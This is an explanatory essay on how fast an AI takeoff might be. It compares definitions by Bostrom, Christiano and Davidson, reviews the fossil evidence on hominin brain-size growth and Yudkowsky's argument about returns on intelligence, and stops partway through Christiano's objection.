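# What Brain Evolution and Transport History Show About the Speed of AI Takeoff

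## What takeoff speed means and why people look for precedents

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how fast that happens, or how fast AI's effects on the world grow during that period. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters look for precedents in past events. Two common examples are the growth of the brain in the human lineage over the last few million years and the shift from human and animal muscle to engines since the eighteenth century. Forecasters disagree about how much we can learn about machine learning from either example, partly because they use the word "takeoff" for different things.

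Takeoff speed matters mostly because it affects what people could do in the meantime. Tom Davidson (2023) points out in his *Takeoff speeds report* that a fast takeoff would leave less time to respond to early evidence of danger. It would also give whoever was ahead a better chance of staying there. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, think a slow takeoff could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had gone before, because by then the problem would look imminent to everyone. They conclude that people should push for a slow takeoff but aim today's research at a fast one, because little other work will get done in that case.

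### Two definitions

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by how long a machine takes to go from roughly human level to strong superintelligence, meaning that it is vastly more intelligent than all of present humanity combined. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014) gives his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Other writers set different boundaries, so a six-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom but fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord.

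Bostrom also wrote down a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so when it is higher, the same amount of work produces less improvement. The relation is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything without values for both quantities. Budgets and headcounts show at least part of the effort, but recalcitrance near and above the human level isn't visible, and much of the interest in precedents comes from the hope of learning something about it.

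In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed looking at the economy instead. On his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. The four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two could overlap, any four years containing the one-year doubling would count, and every takeoff in a growing economy would be slow. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year. World output now grows at about 3 per cent a year and doubles roughly every 24 years.

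Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, noticed that this leaves a third possibility, which he calls "no takeoff", where world output never doubles in a single year. Davidson defines takeoff speed by the ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, so he would count the drop from 8 years to 2 as fast, although this history narrowly passes Christiano's test for slow takeoff.

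World output has rarely failed that test. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) examines estimates reaching far back into prehistory and finds one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, of output doubling in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, but the several thousand years around the start of farming probably do, though the records are very sparse.

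"Slow" is a misleading word for a world that might go from ordinary growth to annual doublings in a decade or so. A slow takeoff could even finish before a fast one would have started, if weaker AI systems are useful enough to speed up AI research and so bring the strongest systems forward. For this reason, the post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead, but the older terms have stuck. To assess smoothness, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivered at once.

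The same takeoff can be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. Suppose world output is 100 at the start of 2030 and climbs steadily to 200 by the start of 2034 as useful but sub-human AI spreads through the economy. On 1 January 2034 a laboratory's system reaches human level. Five days later it is strongly superintelligent, and by the end of that year world output is 400. Bostrom's definition makes this a fast takeoff, because the system took only five days to go from human level to strong superintelligence. Under Christiano's it is slow, because output had completed a four-year doubling, from 100 to 200, before the one-year doubling from 200 to 400 began.

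The line between slow and fast on Christiano's test is also thinner than it looks. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* drew a reply, evidently from Christiano himself, with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that world output is just human output plus AI output. Hold human output at 100 and let AI output multiply by a fixed factor every year:

| World output | AI output triples yearly | AI output quadruples yearly |
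|---|---|---|
| Four years before the first one-year doubling begins | 101 | 100 |
| When that doubling begins | 200 | 150 |
| One year later | 400 | 300 |

With tripling, output grows by a factor of 1.98 in the four years beforehand, and a little ordinary growth in the human part brings it just above 2, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. With quadrupling, the factor is only 1.5 and the takeoff is fast. Both histories are smooth. The reply put the chance of a fast takeoff on this test at 40 to 50 per cent, up from 30, with most of that probability on worlds close to the boundary, so I would not rely much on the label alone.

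### Ability, difference and use

People often conflate three trends when they talk about "AI progress." The first is capability, or what a system can do. The second is how much difference a given capability makes to the economy, a war, or the next round of research. The third is diffusion, or how widely people use the system.

Davidson's report distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed" from "impact takeoff speed", and he thinks the second is probably more important and certainly harder to forecast. His main measure of capability is the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they wanted to. He defines takeoff speed as the time this share takes to rise from 20 per cent to 100 per cent. In the summary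 that Open Philanthropy published, his best guess was about three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than four months and a 10 per cent chance of more than twenty years. These estimates cover only what AI *could* do, because the model behind them ignores the lag between developing a system and deploying it.

Even when AI capability grows smoothly, its effect on the world can grow unevenly. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, but the jump from 66 to 200, which also takes a year, transforms society. A large gain in ability can also make little difference if something else is scarce. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level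 of technology stay the same.

Diffusion adds further delays, and researchers seem to expect long ones. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of such gaps to people forecasting different things, such as technical capability, deployment or the transformation of society. I doubt that all 69 years reflect expected diffusion, since rewording a question can move these answers by ten or fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, but the gap is too big for wording alone to explain. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* separates capability from impact most sharply, arguing that a system's impact is still undetermined on the day of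 release because so much depends on the setting people build around it.

The same applies to the precedents. Fossil braincase volume is a rough stand-in for capability, while how widely hominins (members of the human lineage since its split from the chimpanzee lineage) had spread is closer to a measure of what that capability did for them. With engines, gains in top speed and declines in the number of working horses can be decades apart. Someone who uses dates from one measure in the past to forecast a different measure in the future can get almost any takeoff speed they like.

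### The human range

The human range is the span of performance on a task from a human beginner to the best human alive. Its width affects how long machines take to cross it. Suppose machines improve at some task by 50 points a year. If the beginner and the champion are 100 points apart, machines cross the range in two years, and observers see them go quickly from hopeless to unbeatable. If the gap is 2,000 points, the crossing takes forty years at the same rate of improvement.

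Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known advocate of a fast takeoff, has long argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He places the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point on a scale that includes other animals and possible machines. AI Impacts came to the opposite view in *The range of human intelligence*. Measured by performance on tasks people care about, the human range looks large compared with the range below the human level.

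These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the width of the human range can mean either the gap in performance or the gap in development effort. The se­cond is how much harder it is to build a machine that matches the champion than one that matches the beginner. Human brains are nearly identical in design, which might suggest that the gap in effort is small even where the gap in performance is large. AI Impacts warns against relying on this inference. The fact that breaking a random part can make a machine worse doesn't mean that adding a part can make it better. If much of the variation between people comes from harmful mutations, we can infer little from it about how hard the next improvement would be. The remaining approach is to measure directly how long machines take to cross the human range on each task. Even that covers only part of a takeoff, which begins somewhere inside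 the human range and continues far beyond it.

As of December 2026, the best AI systems are in the upper part of the human range or above it on many technical tasks, but they remain uneven on ordinary work. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* reports that leading models passed domain experts on technical and scientific benchmarks in 2025, and forecasts that they will pass top human performers in October 2027. But world output is still growing by a few per cent a year, which is too slow to double it in four years.

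### Why precedents, and why these two

Forecasters normally check their methods against outcomes, but there are hardly any here. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's basic weaknesses. Precedents are a substitute, and Grace gave a sensible defence of them to Daniel Filan in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021). If somebody claims that AI will probably make a huge jump, we can check whether other things make huge jumps, and then whether AI differs from them in some way that would make it more prone to them. Other things also provide many more cases to examine than AI does.

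There are too many precedents to choose from. Comparing AI to the computer, which took decades to become useful, suggests a slow takeoff, while comparing it to the atomic bomb, which went from impossible to city-destroying in a day, suggests a fast one. Alexander, who gives both examples, uses the old idiom "reference class tennis" for trading precedents like this, and he thinks the main parties have all found it hard to stop.

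Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the step from chimpanzees to humans, which was quick by evolutionary standards and ended with one species dominating the planet. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him in 2008, expects something more like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with no single project getting far ahead of the others, though he thinks the economy could end up doubling in months. Christiano has since become the leading gradualist, and he expects weaker AI to change the world a great deal before the strongest kind exists. Grace, of AI Impacts, has mostly gathered evidence, and her impression from narrow tasks such as chess is that machines often take decades to progress through the range of human ability.

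Brain evolution and transport history are better precedents than most of the alternatives. The human lineage is the only known case of general intelligence rising to the point of science and industry, so any estimate of what extra brain adds has to start there. But it is a single case, nobody designed it, and the evidence is fossils and stone tools. In transport, people set out to build machines that would do a job better than muscle could, as AI developers now do with thinking. They left dated speed records and counts of working horses, which show when the machines passed the animals and how long the animals stayed in use afterwards. But those records include no case of an engine designing a better engine.

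## The fossil record of brain size

Brains do not fossilise, but the space inside a fossil skull is a good guide to the size of the brain it held. Anthropologists call this space the endocranial volume and measure it in millilitres. In living people the brain takes up about 92 per cent of it, according to the conversion DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues use in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023).

The traditional way to measure the volume of a fossil braincase is to make a cast of the inside and measure how much water the cast displaces. Researchers now more often scan the skull and calculate the volume by computer. The results usually agree, but *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) reports 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by scan for a skullcap from Ngawi in Java. Damage is probably a bigger source of error than the choice of method, because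 many fossil skulls are incomplete and researchers have to reconstruct the missing parts before measuring.

Dating error is a more serious problem. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, puts the typical standard error at 5 to 8 per cent of a fossil's age. A skull dated to 1.5 million years ago could easily be 100,000 years older or younger, a difference of about 4,000 generations. These dates are too imprecise to show whether brains ever grew quickly over a few hundred generations.

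### From 350 to 1,500 millilitres

Tattersall and colleagues give the following averages for the better-known species and a few of the earliest. A chimpanzee averages 405 ml.

| Species | Millions of years ago | Mean volume (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 | 360–370 | – | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 | 300–350 | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
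| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.6–0.2 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 0.18–0.04 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Palaeolithic | 0.05–0.01 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | over 500 |

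The last column matters as much as the means, because all the data from before four million years ago come from two skulls, and some later species have only a handful.

To turn volumes into a growth rate, we can use the usual formula for doubling time:

doubling time = years elapsed × ln 2 / ln (final volume / initial volume)

Brain size grew from 350 ml to 1,499 ml over seven million years. That is a factor of 4.3, or 2.1 doublings, which works out to one doubling every 3.3 million years. Very little of the growth happened in the first half of that period. Between *Sahelanthropus* and *Australopithecus afarensis*, the average rose by about a fifth in three and a half million years, a pace at which doubling would take about 12 million years. In the last three million years brains have roughly tripled, from 450 ml to today's 1,330 ml, which is one doubling every 1.9 million years. Measuring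 only up to the late Palaeolithic peak gives one doubling every 1.7 million years, as does the straight line that Gingerich fitted to the logarithms of 233 volumes.

### Steady growth or steps

Brains could have grown at the same average rate by growing slightly in most generations, or by staying the same size for half a million years at a time and then growing quickly. If brain evolution is used as a precedent for AI takeoff, these two histories suggest different things about what to expect.

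Gingerich's 233 skulls come from 14 earlier studies and cover the last 3.2 million years. The sample leaves out the robust australopiths, a side branch with very large teeth, and does not separate the rest by species. Gingerich grouped the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, to match the dating error, and tested each stretch of the series against what random wandering would produce. Brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, increased until 1.5 million years ago, hardly changed again until 0.7 million years ago, and then increased until about 10,000 years ago. These phases overlap by several hundred thousand years.

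Gingerich also estimated that brain size changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, where one standard deviation is about 10 per cent of brain size. The median across 814 rates from field studies of living populations is the same. If all of those changes had gone in one direction, the whole rise since *Australopithecus*, about 13 standard deviations, would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or some 2,200 years, but it took more than 120,000 generations. Most of the short-term change must have cancelled out, and some of it probably reflects differences between individuals, since there are only two or three skulls for each date.

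Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, used these rates to estimate how strongly natural selection had to favour larger brains. Random drift alone is unlikely to have produced so much growth, but the pace doesn't require an unusual mechanism. The selection needed over the long run was only about a hundredth as strong as selection on reproductive success itself, and a biologist watching a wild population probably wouldn't detect it.

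In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues used 285 skulls, the largest collection so far, to study whether brains grew during the lifetime of each species or mainly when new species appeared. Because the skulls' dates, body weights and species labels are uncertain, they built 1,000 versions of the dataset with different plausible values and paired them with 1,000 plausible family trees. They then split each skull's age into the average age of its species and the individual's distance from that average. For example, if a species lived 500,000 years ago on average and one skull is 400,000 years old, the model uses both the species average and the fact that the individual lived 100,000 years later. This lets the model separate growth within a species from differences between early and late species.

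Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members. Once the model allowed for body weight and ancestry, neither the average date of a species nor the number of times its lineage had branched had a significant effect of its own. Brain size also increased faster within more recent species, and fastest in Neanderthals. These results held across 24 versions of the model. A weakness is that body weight was missing for 184 of the 285 skulls. Püschel and colleagues filled the gaps by drawing at random from the known range for the species, taking date and region into account only where they had enough specimens. If bodies also grew larger over time in a species with few specimens, some of its apparent gain in relative brain size could be due to larger bodies. But a different way of filling the gaps gave the same results, so this is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

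Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found acceleration, using much less data. They took average brain and body sizes for nine hominin species and used other primates to predict how large each brain should be for its body. The predicted size for *Homo sapiens* was 438 ml, and the actual size was 1,478 ml, or 238 per cent more. They then compared four models of how this excess had grown since the split from chimpanzees, using AICc, a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better. Random wandering scored −14.6, steady growth −17.6, accelerating change with no set direction −21.9, and accelerating growth −23.4. Acceleration therefore has fairly good support against steady growth, although the gap between the top two models is too small to mean much. Nine averages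 can support little more detail than a smooth accelerating curve, so they cannot show a plateau like the one Gingerich found between 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago.

Tattersall and colleagues examined the fossils region by region, without fitting a model, and rejected a smooth trend. In East Africa they found no consistent growth between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. Three skulls from around 1.5 million years ago measure 804 to 900 ml, a slightly later one from Olduvai Gorge measures 1,067 ml, and one from Olorgesailie, about 900,000 years old, measures only 700 to 800 ml. *Homo heidelbergensis* then appears with a mean of 1,227 ml. But in Java, volumes rose from 917 ml at Sangiran, an early site, to 1,148 ml at Ngandong, a much later one. Brains also grew separately in the lines leading to Neanderthals and to modern humans. Tattersall and colleagues conclude that most, if not all,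 increases coincided with the arrival of new species, which is close to the opposite of what Püschel and colleagues found.

### Why the analyses disagree

Much of this disagreement is about where one species ends and the next begins. If the Ngandong skulls belong to *Homo erectus*, then *Homo erectus* evolved a larger brain over time. If they belong to a separate species, as Tattersall and colleagues think possible, they show that a new species appeared with a larger brain.

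Du, Zipkin and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (2018). The average brain size for a group of species can rise because existing species change, because larger-brained species appear, or because smaller-brained ones die out. For example, if there are two species with brains of 450 and 900 ml and the smaller-brained one goes extinct, the average rises from 675 to 900 ml without any growth in either species. Du and colleagues found that growth within lineages accounted for 88 per cent of the hominin increase when they used a few broad species, and 64 per cent when they used more, narrower ones. Both figures are majorities, which favours Püschel and colleagues, but changing the species labels moved about a quarter of the total increase from growth within lineages to the appearance and extinction of species.

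The results also depend on the width of the time bins. When Gingerich repeated the analysis with 50,000-year bins, the two growth phases could no longer be distinguished from random wandering. With 200,000-year bins, the growth phases remained but the plateaus started to look random. A single line fitted to all the skulls shows steady growth, as it would for nearly any series that ends much higher than it began. Gingerich sensibly prefers 100,000 years because it matches the dating error, but the fossil data don't require that width.

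Even if researchers agreed completely about species and bins, there would still be gaps between the fossils. Du and colleagues calculated how much brains would grow under steady natural selection of typical strength for larger size. They used a rate of about 0.0017 per cent per generation, which compounds to a factor of 1.2 over 300,000 years. Actual growth within lineages was slower in almost every period. They infer that selection came in episodes separated by stasis or drift, all too brief to distinguish in the fossil record. Both camps could therefore be right, because growth that looks gradual across hundreds of thousands of years may consist of short bursts.

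The newest test shows that fossils can settle little about how brain size evolved. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, compared six models of evolution using 63 fossil skulls of *Homo*. Random drift best explained the main change in braincase shape, and stasis best explained braincase size, while gradual selection for larger size got almost no support. This seems to conflict with the table above and with Roseman and Auerbach's finding that drift is too slow. But Hubbe and Harvati had at most six time steps per lineage, and the earliest step had two skulls. Their method selects a simple model unless there is clear evidence for a more complex one, which six time steps rarely provide. They also measured the outside of the skull, including brow ridges, and recommend repeating the test with internal volumes.

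Some conclusions hold whichever method is used. Brains grew far more in the last two million years than in the five million before. Several analyses place an upturn near two million years ago. DeSilva and colleagues found one there by searching for changes of slope, and their critics got nearly the same date. Researchers have also repeatedly found a slowdown after about 1.5 million years ago, and Diniz Filho (2019) traces this finding back to work from the 1970s and 1990s. The evidence for acceleration is good over the full seven million years but weaker within the last two million, where it depends on how one treats the slowdown.

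The fossil record shows no clear case of a sudden jump in brain size. The best candidate is the arrival of *Homo heidelbergensis* in Africa. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Growth just before this one was close to zero, so we have to use the long-run average rate as the baseline. Measured from the Daka skull from Ethiopia, which is a million years old and 995 ml, the increase equals 500,000 years of average growth in about 400,000 years, which is hardly a jump. Measured from the smaller Olorgesailie skull, it equals about 1.2 million years of average growth in 300,000 years. The size of the largest step in the record therefore depends on which of the two skulls is used as the starting point. Even the larger estimate covers a period of some 12,000 generations.

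### Exceptions and the recent decline

Not every hominin lineage grew a large brain. *Homo floresiensis*, which was about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores within the last 100,000 years, had a brain of about 426 ml. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa around 300,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues estimate its brain size at 465 to 560 ml, while Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, extends the range to 610 ml. Both species had brains not much larger than an australopith's when other hominins had brains more than twice as large. Gingerich excluded them from the main series, so that series covers only lineages whose brains grew. Püschel and colleagues found that the two species did not substantially change their results.

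It is unclear whether these brains stayed small or became small. Tattersall and colleagues think they probably stayed small, and would remove both species from the genus *Homo*. A 2015 study of teeth, *Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications*, instead traces the Flores species to early *Homo erectus* from Java, whose brain was about twice the size. Hominins reached Flores around a million years ago, so on this account the brain halved in roughly 900,000 years or less, about twice as fast as it doubled in our own ancestors. If so, hominin evolution had no built-in tendency toward larger brains, and the trend could reverse quickly where a large brain was not a net advantage.

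Our own brains also seem to have shrunk. The means in the table fall from 1,499 ml in the late Palaeolithic to 1,330 ml today, a drop of 11 per cent. DeSilva and colleagues list 19 studies reporting a decline, with an average of 8.5 per cent, and date most of it to between 5,000 and 3,000 years ago. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed part of their data and found no decline in the last 300,000 years. They objected that recent skulls dominated the sample. More than half of the 987 skulls came from the last 100 years, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas.

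The dispute is again about how to group the skulls by time. Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the skulls within each century so that the many recent ones would not dominate the results. DeSilva and colleagues reply that this gives one unusual skull from a thinly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. When they used broader geological periods and a revised dataset, they found the decline again. Some decline since the Ice Age is probably real, because researchers have found it in skulls from several continents and with different methods. The date of 5,000 to 3,000 years ago is much less certain, because it depends on the part of the dataset with the fewest skulls.

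Explanations for the decline are speculative. DeSilva and colleagues suggest that people in larger, more cooperative societies could rely on what others knew, and so needed less brain tissue, which takes a lot of energy to maintain. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that symbolic thought, which they link to the invention of language, produced better results with less tissue.

### What volume cannot show

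A braincase gives the total size of a brain and a faint impression of its surface. It does not show how many neurons the brain had, how densely they were packed or how they were connected. Specialists can sometimes make out traces of folds on the inner surface of a skull, but they often disagree about how to interpret them. *Australopithecus sediba* had a brain of only 420 ml, smaller than the average for its older relatives, yet the front of its brain apparently had more human-like proportions. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours but had a longer, lower shape.

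Adjusting for body size helps only up to a point. Researchers usually predict brain size from body weight raised to some power, then measure how far the real brain exceeds the prediction. Mahon notes that they have used powers from about 0.55 to 0.8. An animal twice as heavy as another should have a brain 1.5 times as large under the lower power and 1.7 times as large under the higher one. The choice of power can change how exceptional a species looks, and body weight is an estimate for most fossils.

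Brain size is also a poor guide to what an animal can do. Gorillas and oxen both have brains of about 500 g, and some elephant seals have brains of around 1,200 g, as do some humans. Crows show sophisticated behaviour with brains of 6 to 15 g. Among living people, healthy brains range from about 1,100 to 1,800 g with no obvious corresponding difference in intellect, and Albert Einstein's was slightly smaller than average. *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's.

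## What brain growth implies about the returns on intelligence

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so the growth of hominin brains is evidence about the value of extra thinking, even though volume is a poor guide to how well an animal thinks. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the fullest version of this argument. It examines the returns on cognitive investment, meaning how much extra ability comes from a given addition of brain, computing power or design effort. If each step up in ability takes ten times as much investment as the last, an AI improving itself will soon stall. If each step takes about the same investment, each gain helps to produce the next, and progress speeds up. Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is evidence against the first possibility.

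### The energy cost of thinking

The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscle or the immune system. Natural selection favours animals that use energy where it yields the most offspring. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should therefore yield about as many offspring in the brain as anywhere else in the body.

Suppose a mutation makes the brain more efficient, so that the same thinking takes only 19 per cent of the body's energy. If more thinking would bring little benefit, animals do best to save the energy, and brains shrink. If more thinking is still valuable, brains can grow, because each unit of energy now produces more thinking. Economists call this the Jevons paradox: cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total. Hominin brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that the benefits of extra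 thinking did not fall off sharply.

A simple model shows how sharp the fall would have to be. Let C be the amount of thinking an animal does, and suppose C equals the brain's energy use multiplied by its efficiency. Energy spent elsewhere in the body has a fixed value per unit. If efficiency doubles, the best brain size changes as follows:

| Benefit from thinking | Brain's energy use | Amount of thinking |
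|---|---|---|
| Grows with the square root of C | Doubles | Quadruples |
| Grows with the logarithm of C | Stays the same | Doubles |
| Levels off towards a ceiling (−1/C) | Falls by 29 per cent | Rises by 41 per cent |

With a logarithmic benefit, each doubling of thinking adds the same amount to an animal's reproductive success, so equal gains require exponentially more thinking. Yudkowsky wants to rule out this pattern, which is also the exact point at which greater efficiency leaves brain size unchanged. Brain growth therefore suggests that returns were better than logarithmic, but only if efficiency was what changed. Even with a logarithmic benefit, brains would grow if food became easier to get or if outwitting rivals began to matter more. Yudkowsky thinks hominins increasingly competed by intelligence, which weakens the inference. At a minimum, extra tissue must have produced some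 extra thinking while brains were growing, and that thinking must have led to some extra offspring.

The same reasoning applies to the apparent shrinking of brains since the Ice Age. Yudkowsky grants that if brains have recently come to use fewer resources, then either thinking or brain tissue now brings smaller returns than it used to. This would not mean that people have become less intelligent, since a more efficient brain can do the same work with less tissue.

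He also concedes that the record provides very few numbers. By his count, a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, meaning how the brain processes information. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, he argues, so if a larger brain were enough to turn an australopith into a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. Gingerich's rates support this argument, since they would have allowed brains to grow far faster than they did. Because size and algorithms improved together, we can't tell from the fossils what extra size alone would have achieved.

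It's also unclear what stopped the growth. Large heads make childbirth dangerous, which could explain why brains are no bigger even if bigger ones would be much more capable. But many people with heads well above the average size were born safely, so this limit may not have been tight. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3, so it accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation, and childhood nutrition may explain some of that.

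The record of brain evolution rules out the claim that large gains in ability always need exponentially more hardware, because human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times the size of an ape's.

### Did later gains take longer?

The second part of the argument compares how long two steps in human evolution took. Yudkowsky puts the first, from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, at roughly 3.2 million years, and the second, from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, at roughly 1.8 million. If the second step had been ten times as hard as the first, it should have taken about 32 million years under the same selection pressure.

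One objection is that anthropologists did not choose these species to mark equal steps in ability. Yudkowsky replies that the graph of brain size, along with the evidence of tools, campfires and throats suited to speech, looks either straight or somewhat accelerating. The average volumes in the previous section fit this. They grew by a factor of about 1.85 in the 1.9 million years from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo ergaster*, and by 1.8 in the next 1.5 million years. But nobody knows whether equal increases in volume correspond to equal increases in ability.

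Steady progress could also hide diminishing returns if selection for intelligence kept getting stronger. Each gain would have been harder than the last, but stronger selection would have made up for the difficulty. Yudkowsky thinks selection on brains probably did intensify, and that this could account for all of the apparent acceleration. He therefore claims only that returns were roughly constant for a given amount of selection.

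He also argues from the absence of competitors. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve, the leading species should have slowed down and others caught up. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over the world with far better poison than the rest, but only one species has language and technology. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because humans did have a close competitor, the Neanderthals, until about 40,000 years ago. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is so wide today partly because the species in between are extinct.

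### How fast a useful mutation spreads

Yudkowsky uses two formulas from population genetics to limit how far returns could have fallen. Suppose carriers of a new mutation leave on average 1 + s offspring for every one left by other members of the population. If s is small and the population has N members, then approximately:

chance that the mutation spreads to everyone = 2s

generations it takes to do so = 2 ln(N) / s

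He gives the example of a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is 13.1, so the mutation takes 2 × 13.1 / 0.03, or about 875 generations, to spread. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years. The mutation has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all, because most new mutations disappear by chance while they still have few carriers. On average it would have to arise about 17 times before it spread.

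Population size matters little, because it enters through a logarithm. In a population of 10,000, the same mutation would take 614 generations. The size of the advantage matters far more:

| Advantage (s) | Chance of spreading | Generations (N = 500,000) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 220,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

In the roughly 120,000 generations since *Australopithecus*, a new mutation with an advantage below about 0.02 per cent could not have spread to everyone. Yudkowsky concludes that the benefit of each improvement can't have collapsed as brains became more sophisticated, because evolution would then have nearly stopped. Stronger selection couldn't have made up for such a collapse, because stronger selection for a mutation means that the mutation brings more offspring.

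The bound has two weaknesses. First, it applies to returns measured in offspring, not in ability. Yudkowsky gives the example of runaway sexual selection, in which everybody wants the cleverest available mate and a tiny gain in intelligence brings a large gain in offspring. Mutations that increase intelligence could then spread even if the returns in ability were falling steeply. An AI working on a scientific problem does not get a similarly large reward for being slightly more intelligent.

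Second, the formulas describe a single new mutation that spreads from one carrier to the whole population. But brain size depends on many genes, and selection can increase it by making variants that are already common slightly more common, without any of them reaching everyone. The 0.02 per cent figure is therefore not a minimum for every genetic change that contributed to larger brains.

The 875 generations that a mutation of this strength takes to spread also limit how many improvements could build on one another. A mutation that helps only those who already have another can't spread until the other is common. The roughly 280,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees were enough for about 320 such mutations to spread one after another, though many more could have spread in parallel. This may be why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains rather than a new organ.

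### From natural selection to engineers

Yudkowsky himself uses the 875 generations mainly to show how slow natural selection is compared with a designer. He asks the reader to imagine that every 2 per cent improvement to car engines since the Model T had only a 4 per cent chance of being adopted, and that adoption took a thousand generations. Evolution has had a head start of hundreds of millions of years, but it is an inefficient process.

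However, natural selection used a very large number of trials. In his example, 875 generations of 500,000 individuals come to about 440 million lives, each of which tested the mutation against everything that happens to an animal. No laboratory can run that many tests of a new brain. A designer needs far fewer tests because designers can think ahead, but there is no way to convert generations of apes into years of research.

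Yudkowsky assumes that engineers will find each stage easier than natural selection did. He would be astonished if they took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution needed vastly longer for the first stage than for the second. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have, and argues that people who can bake the cake should be able to manage the icing.

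He admits that the early stages might be far easier for engineers than for evolution, and the last stage only slightly easier. He considers this unlikely because nothing in particular suggests it. However, AI has not developed in the order that animals did. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no machine could hold a sensible conversation. It's therefore hard to say which AI system, if any, corresponded to *Homo erectus*, and we can't predict much from the timing of evolution's stages until someone can match them to stages of AI.

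### Christiano's objection

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) accepts that humans overtook other apes very quickly, but he doesn't think we should expect AI to do the same, because natural selection wasn't favoring the abilities that made humans so powerful. A chimpanzee leaves more offspring by finding food, avoiding danger and dealing with other chimpanzees. Its reproductive success hardly depends on science, technology or the ability to build up knowledge over generations. Simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at these things, but natural selection would go millions of years without favoring those changes.

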